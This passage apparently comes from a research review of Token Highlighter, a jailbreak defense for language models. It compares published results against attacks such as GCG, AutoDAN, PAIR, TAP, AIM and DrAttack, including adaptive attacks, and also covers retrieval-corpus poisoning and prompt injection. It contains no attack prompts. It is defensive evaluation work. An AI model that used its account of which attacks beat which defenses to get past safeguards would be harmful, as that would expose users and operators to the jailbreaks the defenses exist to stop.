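Token Highlighter did well here, as did nearly every other defense, and the small drop in its win rate is within the margin of error. Gradient Cuff had almost the same results on both scores. Even random soft removal came close, letting 18 jailbreaks through compared with 11 for Token Highlighter. So few attacks succeeded that these results can't be used to rank the better defenses, and the evidence for choosing tokens by their gradients comes almost entirely from Vicuna.

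A β of 0.5 was enough for LLaMA-2 but gave Vicuna very little protection, so an operator can't simply copy β from one model to another. This difference is to be expected if the defense depends on the model's own safety training, since a model that refuses more readily needs less added protection.

### Running time

Hu and colleagues timed all the defenses on Vicuna with 25 AlpacaEval questions. They report that Token Highlighter was the only one with a low attack success rate, a high win rate and a short running time. SmoothLLM and Semantic Smoothing each used 50 altered copies of every prompt, which would add to their running time.

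With 50 copies, the smoothing defenses look slower than they have to be. Lin and colleagues tested their own smoothing defense on Llama-2 with 10 copies and with 2. The running time fell from 7.7 to 1.6 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single run, and the success rate of GCG rose by at most half a percentage point. Token Highlighter would probably still be faster than a two-copy defense, but by a much smaller margin. The 25 harmless questions came from a set of mostly short prompts, so they give little evidence of how long the backward pass takes on very long prompts.

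### Attacks designed against the defense

The attacks in the main comparison did not take Token Highlighter into account. Lin and colleagues call adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defense, a more rigorous test. Hu and colleagues tested adaptive versions of two of their six attacks, GCG and TAP. Adaptive GCG used full knowledge of the defense, while adaptive TAP revised its prompts based on the defended model's responses.

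On Vicuna, the ASR rose by 10 points for GCG and by 4 points for TAP. On LLaMA-2, it rose by 2 points for GCG and by 1 point for TAP. Hu and colleagues call these increases minor, which is fair for three of the four. But GCG's ASR on Vicuna had been 14%, so the number of successful prompts rose by roughly 70%.

A small rise in the authors' own test shows only that their two attacks did not get around the defense, and attackers might build better ones. Small rises are also fairly common in such tests. When Lin and colleagues adapted PAIR to each defense on Vicuna, PAIR's success rate rose from 52% to 60% against SmoothLLM and from 20% to 22% against their own method. But Gradient Cuff's refusal rate fell by almost half when its authors adapted PAIR to it. Hu and colleagues did not adapt PAIR to Token Highlighter, so it has no comparable result.

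## How it fared on newer models and attacks

Later tests of Token Highlighter on newer models all came from researchers presenting their own attack or defense. In January 2025, researchers introducing a new attack found that Token Highlighter lowered the attack's success rate from 95.4% to 46.3% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but only from 68.3% to 62.5% on the 70-billion-parameter version.

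### Attention to the harmful request

Hu and colleagues, who developed Token Highlighter, ran the next test in July 2025. Their paper, *Attention Slipping*, proposes an explanation of why jailbreaks work and a new defense based on that explanation.

Each time a model writes a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. The starting point is the finding, described earlier, that a harmful request gets less of this weight inside a jailbreak prompt than on its own.

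Attention to the request drops partly because any added text takes up some of the attention weight. But length can't explain the whole drop, because the GCG suffix stayed at 60 tokens throughout the search and attention to the request still fell as the search improved the suffix.

AutoDAN and many-shot prompts have no similar record of gradual improvement, so Hu and colleagues started with the finished jailbreaks. They replaced a random share of the jailbreak text with a meaningless placeholder, from all of it down to none. The more of the text they left intact, the less attention the request received and the more often the attack succeeded. At stronger settings of SmoothLLM, as with Token Highlighter, the request received more attention and fewer attacks succeeded.

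Hu and colleagues conclude that the loss of attention causes the jailbreak. Like the Token Highlighter results, these experiments show only a correlation, because each also changed the jailbreak text.

Their new defense, Attention Sharpening, comes closer to a causal test because it changes the attention but not the prompt. It divides the model's attention scores by a number T below 1 before turning them into weights, which widens the differences between tokens. For example, two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 normally split the weight 73% to 27%. With T at 0.4, the scores become 5 and 2.5, and the split is 92% to 8%. The prompt's total weight stays the same.

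Sharpening attention blocked about half of the jailbreaks. It favors whichever tokens already score highest, which may belong to the request or to the jailbreak text. Hu and colleagues expect it to help either way. More attention to the request could bring back the refusal, while more attention to the jailbreak text could make the model overlook the harmful request and write something harmless. Because the second effect takes attention away from the request, the lower success rate can't confirm their explanation. A better test would raise the attention weights on the request alone and check whether the model refuses again.

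### Scores on four newer models

The same paper compares three defenses on four open chat models from 2023 and 2024. Hu and colleagues again turned 100 AdvBench requests into jailbreak prompts, using GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking. They kept only the prompts that had succeeded, so the ASR without a defense is 100%. Token Highlighter ran with α = 0.25 and β = 0.5. Each cell for a defense gives the ASR and then the win rate, in percent.

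| Model | Win rate with no defense | Token Highlighter | Attention Sharpening | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 79.5 | 76 / 79.1 | 75 / 78.1 | 64 / 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.1 | 64 / 80.5 | 53 / 76.0 | 26 / 62.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.8 | 28 / 84.6 | 47 / 84.4 | 9 / 67.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87.1 | 25 / 87.4 | 28 / 84.4 | 17 / 71.7 |
| Average | 83.2 | 48 / 82.9 | 51 / 80.7 | 29 / 66.1 |

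The average ASR of 48% is not directly comparable with the 14.2% on Vicuna, because the undefended ASRs differed and the Vicuna figure was measured at β = 0.3, not the 0.5 used here. Vicuna's undefended ASR was 73.0%. With the defense, about a fifth as many jailbreaks worked at β = 0.3, and about four fifths as many at β = 0.5. By this rough measure, Mistral responded much as Vicuna had, while Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 were closer to LLaMA-2, where about a sixth as many worked.

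Part of the drop may also be due to chance. A jailbreak that works once can fail on a second try, so if the models sampled new replies, some of the selected prompts would have failed even without the defense.

Hu and colleagues chose β to match the ASR of Attention Sharpening, so the 48% isn't the best that Token Highlighter could do on these models. Lower values of β stopped more GCG prompts in the attention experiment, but that experiment didn't measure the win rate. The table does show that the mild setting hardly affects ordinary answers. The average win rate fell by 0.2 points, and on two models it rose slightly, which is well within the margin of error.

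The defenses were also only loosely matched. On Llama-3.1, Token Highlighter let through 28% of the jailbreaks and Attention Sharpening 47%, at nearly the same win rate. SmoothLLM ran at a much stronger setting than either, and might have kept more of its win rate at a milder one. On these scores, Token Highlighter did slightly better on average than the defense proposed to replace it.

Their main argument for Attention Sharpening is therefore that it uses less memory. They count only two extra passes through the model for Token Highlighter, so time is a minor issue, but they estimate that it doubles GPU memory use. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up about 16 GB. Their formula adds about as much again for gradients, plus a smaller amount that grows with the length of the text. Attention Sharpening needs no gradients and adds no memory.

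The doubling looks avoidable, though, because the influence score uses only the gradients of the prompt's embeddings, and a program can compute those without storing a gradient for every weight in the model. It would still have to store the forward pass's intermediate results for the backward pass, and these take up more memory as the prompt gets longer.

### SelfGrader's comparison

The broadest outside test of Token Highlighter is in *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, posted April 2026), which presents a detector of the same name. The detector gives a model the prompt along with some graded examples, asks for a numerical score of how malicious the prompt is, and reads the probabilities the model assigns to the possible numbers. It does the same for how benign the prompt is, combines the two scores, and blocks the prompt if the result passes a threshold.

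Zhang and colleagues compared Token Highlighter with other defenses on six sets of jailbreaks. Three came from GCG, AutoDAN and DrAttack, which disguises a request by splitting it into parts. The others were prompts collected from the internet, harmful requests in Bengali, and attacks from a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks. On Llama-3-8B, they ran the tests four times with different random seeds, which the original paper had not done.

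On that model, Token Highlighter lowered the average ASR from 9.98% to 3.34%. Gradient Cuff lowered it to 2.39% and SelfGrader to 0.11%. More than half of Token Highlighter's improvement came from the multi-turn set, where the ASR fell from 22.7% to zero. Against GCG, the ASR fell only from 13% to 7.25%, the same as with Gradient Cuff. Few attacks succeeded even without a defense, so the one-point gap between the two older defenses, Token Highlighter and Gradient Cuff, means little. On Qwen2.5-7B, Token Highlighter had the lower ASR of the two.

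The table gives the average ASR, in percent, on all four models in the study. The last two columns show the share of jailbreaks that Zhang and colleagues counted as getting past Token Highlighter and the share of harmless prompts they counted as blocked.

| Model | No defense | Token Highlighter | Gradient Cuff | SelfGrader | Jailbreaks passed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
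| Llama-3-8B | 9.98 | 3.34 | 2.39 | 0.11 | 7.55 | 99.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.93 | 3.10 | 9.85 | 0.00 | 23.93 | 99.18 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 99.18 |
| Vicuna-13B | 54.94 | 24.36 | out of memory on one set | 7.45 | 87.99 | 99.18 |

Zhang and colleagues define the pass guardrail rate (PGR) as the share of jailbreaks that get past a defense. This is easy to measure for a detector, which either blocks each prompt or forwards it to the model. Token Highlighter never blocks a prompt, so there is no natural way to calculate its PGR.

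The resulting numbers are hard to explain. If altering a prompt counted as blocking it, no jailbreak would have passed, yet 88% did on Vicuna. If only a refusal counted, the model would have refused 99% of harmless questions. But Hu and colleagues measured an 80.5% win rate for Token Highlighter on Qwen2.5-7B using the same 805 AlpacaEval questions, and a model that refused nearly all of them could not have scored so high. A much stronger setting might explain many refusals, but not the result on Qwen3.5-9B, where the defense supposedly let every jailbreak through while blocking nearly every harmless prompt. These two columns are therefore poor evidence that Token Highlighter refuses harmless requests.

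The attack success rate is more informative because it depends on whether the final response was harmful, but it isn't directly comparable with Hu and colleagues' figures.

### Time and memory

Zhang and colleagues also report that Token Highlighter took 27.78 seconds per prompt on Llama-3-8B, about 36 times as long as SelfGrader, and used about 29 GB of additional GPU memory. The model alone took 0.86 seconds to answer. These results contradict the original paper, which presented a short running time as one of the defense's main advantages.

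In this comparison, latency means the time a defense adds. SelfGrader finishes its check before the model starts to answer, so its added time is easy to separate. Token Highlighter's second step works while the model is answering, and the definition doesn't specify whether the time spent writing the answer counts. Even including that time would not account for 27 seconds if the method adds only two passes.

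The setup may have been slow for defenses that use gradients. Gradient Cuff took 39.76 seconds in this test, compared with 4.59 seconds in its authors' own test on Vicuna, though the prompts were different. Token Highlighter also used more extra memory on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (29.5 GB) than on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna (28.7 GB), although storing gradients for a larger model should take more. The measurements reflect one implementation on one server and probably overstate the time and memory the method requires.

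Zhang and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on Llama-3-8B. Token Highlighter reduced TAP's success rate from 14% to 5%, but in that implementation it ran out of memory on the other two attacks, which succeeded 49% and 91% of the time without a defense. GradSafe, another defense that computes gradients, failed on the same two. Gradient Cuff, which only estimates its gradient, completed both tests and reduced the attacks' success rates to 0% and 1%.

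### Finding poisoned documents

The influence score has also been used outside jailbreak defense. In June 2026, *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRACE, a detector for systems that retrieve documents and give them to a language model along with the user's question. An attacker can plant documents in such a system that all support the same false answer to a particular question. Pin-Yu Chen co-authored both the TRACE and Token Highlighter papers.

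TRACE works in two rounds:

1. It replaces the sentence of agreement with "Yes, the answer is:" and finds the five most influential tokens in each retrieved document, ignoring punctuation, very common words and words from the question. It joins neighboring tokens into phrases and keeps any phrase that turns up in enough of the documents.
2. It takes each of these phrases as the new target response and measures influence again. If the same influential token now recurs in enough documents, TRACE raises an alarm.

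It doesn't shrink any embeddings. The recurring phrase is often the false answer itself, so the alarm can also show an operator what the attacker wanted the model to tell users.

Chen and colleagues tested TRACE with five retrieved documents per question. At a balanced setting, it detected 88% of the poisoned sets and raised false alarms on 13% of the clean ones, averaged over three models. A stricter setting lowered the false alarm rate to about 8%. Clean documents can also agree because the answer is true, and on 17 clean sets chosen for such agreement, the false alarm rate was 39%.

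False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 questions retrieve poisoned documents, the balanced setting catches about nine of them and raises about 130 false alarms. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first screening step, with a further check before the system blocks anything. TRACE can also miss a single poisoned document because it depends on repetition.

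Two of their results bear on Token Highlighter. Changing the wording of the target sentence hardly affected detection, much as Hu and colleagues had found for the sentence of agreement. Leaving punctuation in the ranking raised the false alarm rate from 13% to 73%. Punctuation evidently scores high in many kinds of text, which is consistent with Token Highlighter highlighting question marks in harmless prompts. Token Highlighter doesn't filter out punctuation, so its critical set may include punctuation that has little to do with the attack.

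TRACE's running time also casts doubt on the 27.78 seconds. It took about nine seconds per question on Qwen-3.5-4B and about 1.2 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B, although it had to compute influence scores for five documents and then repeat the process for each candidate phrase. Hardware and text length may differ between the studies, but the ranking step can clearly be fast on a model of that size.

### Changes in the attacks

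Some of the attacks in the original evaluation no longer work well on newer models, even without a defense. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 19 attacks on six models, with a fixed number of tries for each type of attack. AIM succeeded on every request with Vicuna, on 33% with Llama 3, and on none with GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. GCG prompts succeeded on every request with Vicuna but on only 2% with Claude Sonnet 4. An attack that disguises the request as part of another task still succeeded on 98% of requests with GPT-4o and 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.

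Luo and Han left out defenses that work inside the model, so they did not test Token Highlighter. Their figures still affect how to interpret its earlier scores, because blocking AIM was useful on Vicuna but would add nothing on a model that already refuses it. Similarly, almost none of the attacks in Zhang and colleagues' main test worked on Qwen3.5-9B, even without a defense.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) describe a more basic problem for defenses that alter the prompt. They studied fluent jailbreaks whose harmful content is the meaning of the whole text, so no short group of tokens carries the attack. On open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, erase-and-check performed the same no matter how many tokens it deleted, and a perplexity filter flagged nothing in 3,000 trials.

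They didn't test Token Highlighter, and their argument applies to it only in part. Its critical set can be spread across the prompt, and the defense blocked most AIM prompts on Vicuna, even though AIM is a fluent role-play. But it assumes that weakening a minority of the tokens will break the attack. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption could fail against DrAttack. Token Highlighter lowered DrAttack's ASR from 10% to 6.5% on Llama-3-8B and from 78% to 41% on Vicuna-13B, the smallest proportional reductions among the six sets on those models. With only 100 prompts per model, this is weak evidence.

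These tests also leave out AI agents, which read web pages, files and the output of other programs. An attacker can hide instructions in that material, which is called prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues tested most of their defenses against it but give no result for Token Highlighter. Agents often work with very long prompts, which need the most memory for the backward pass. With a critical set of a quarter of the tokens, Token Highlighter would also weaken a lot of text that the agent needs to read accurately.
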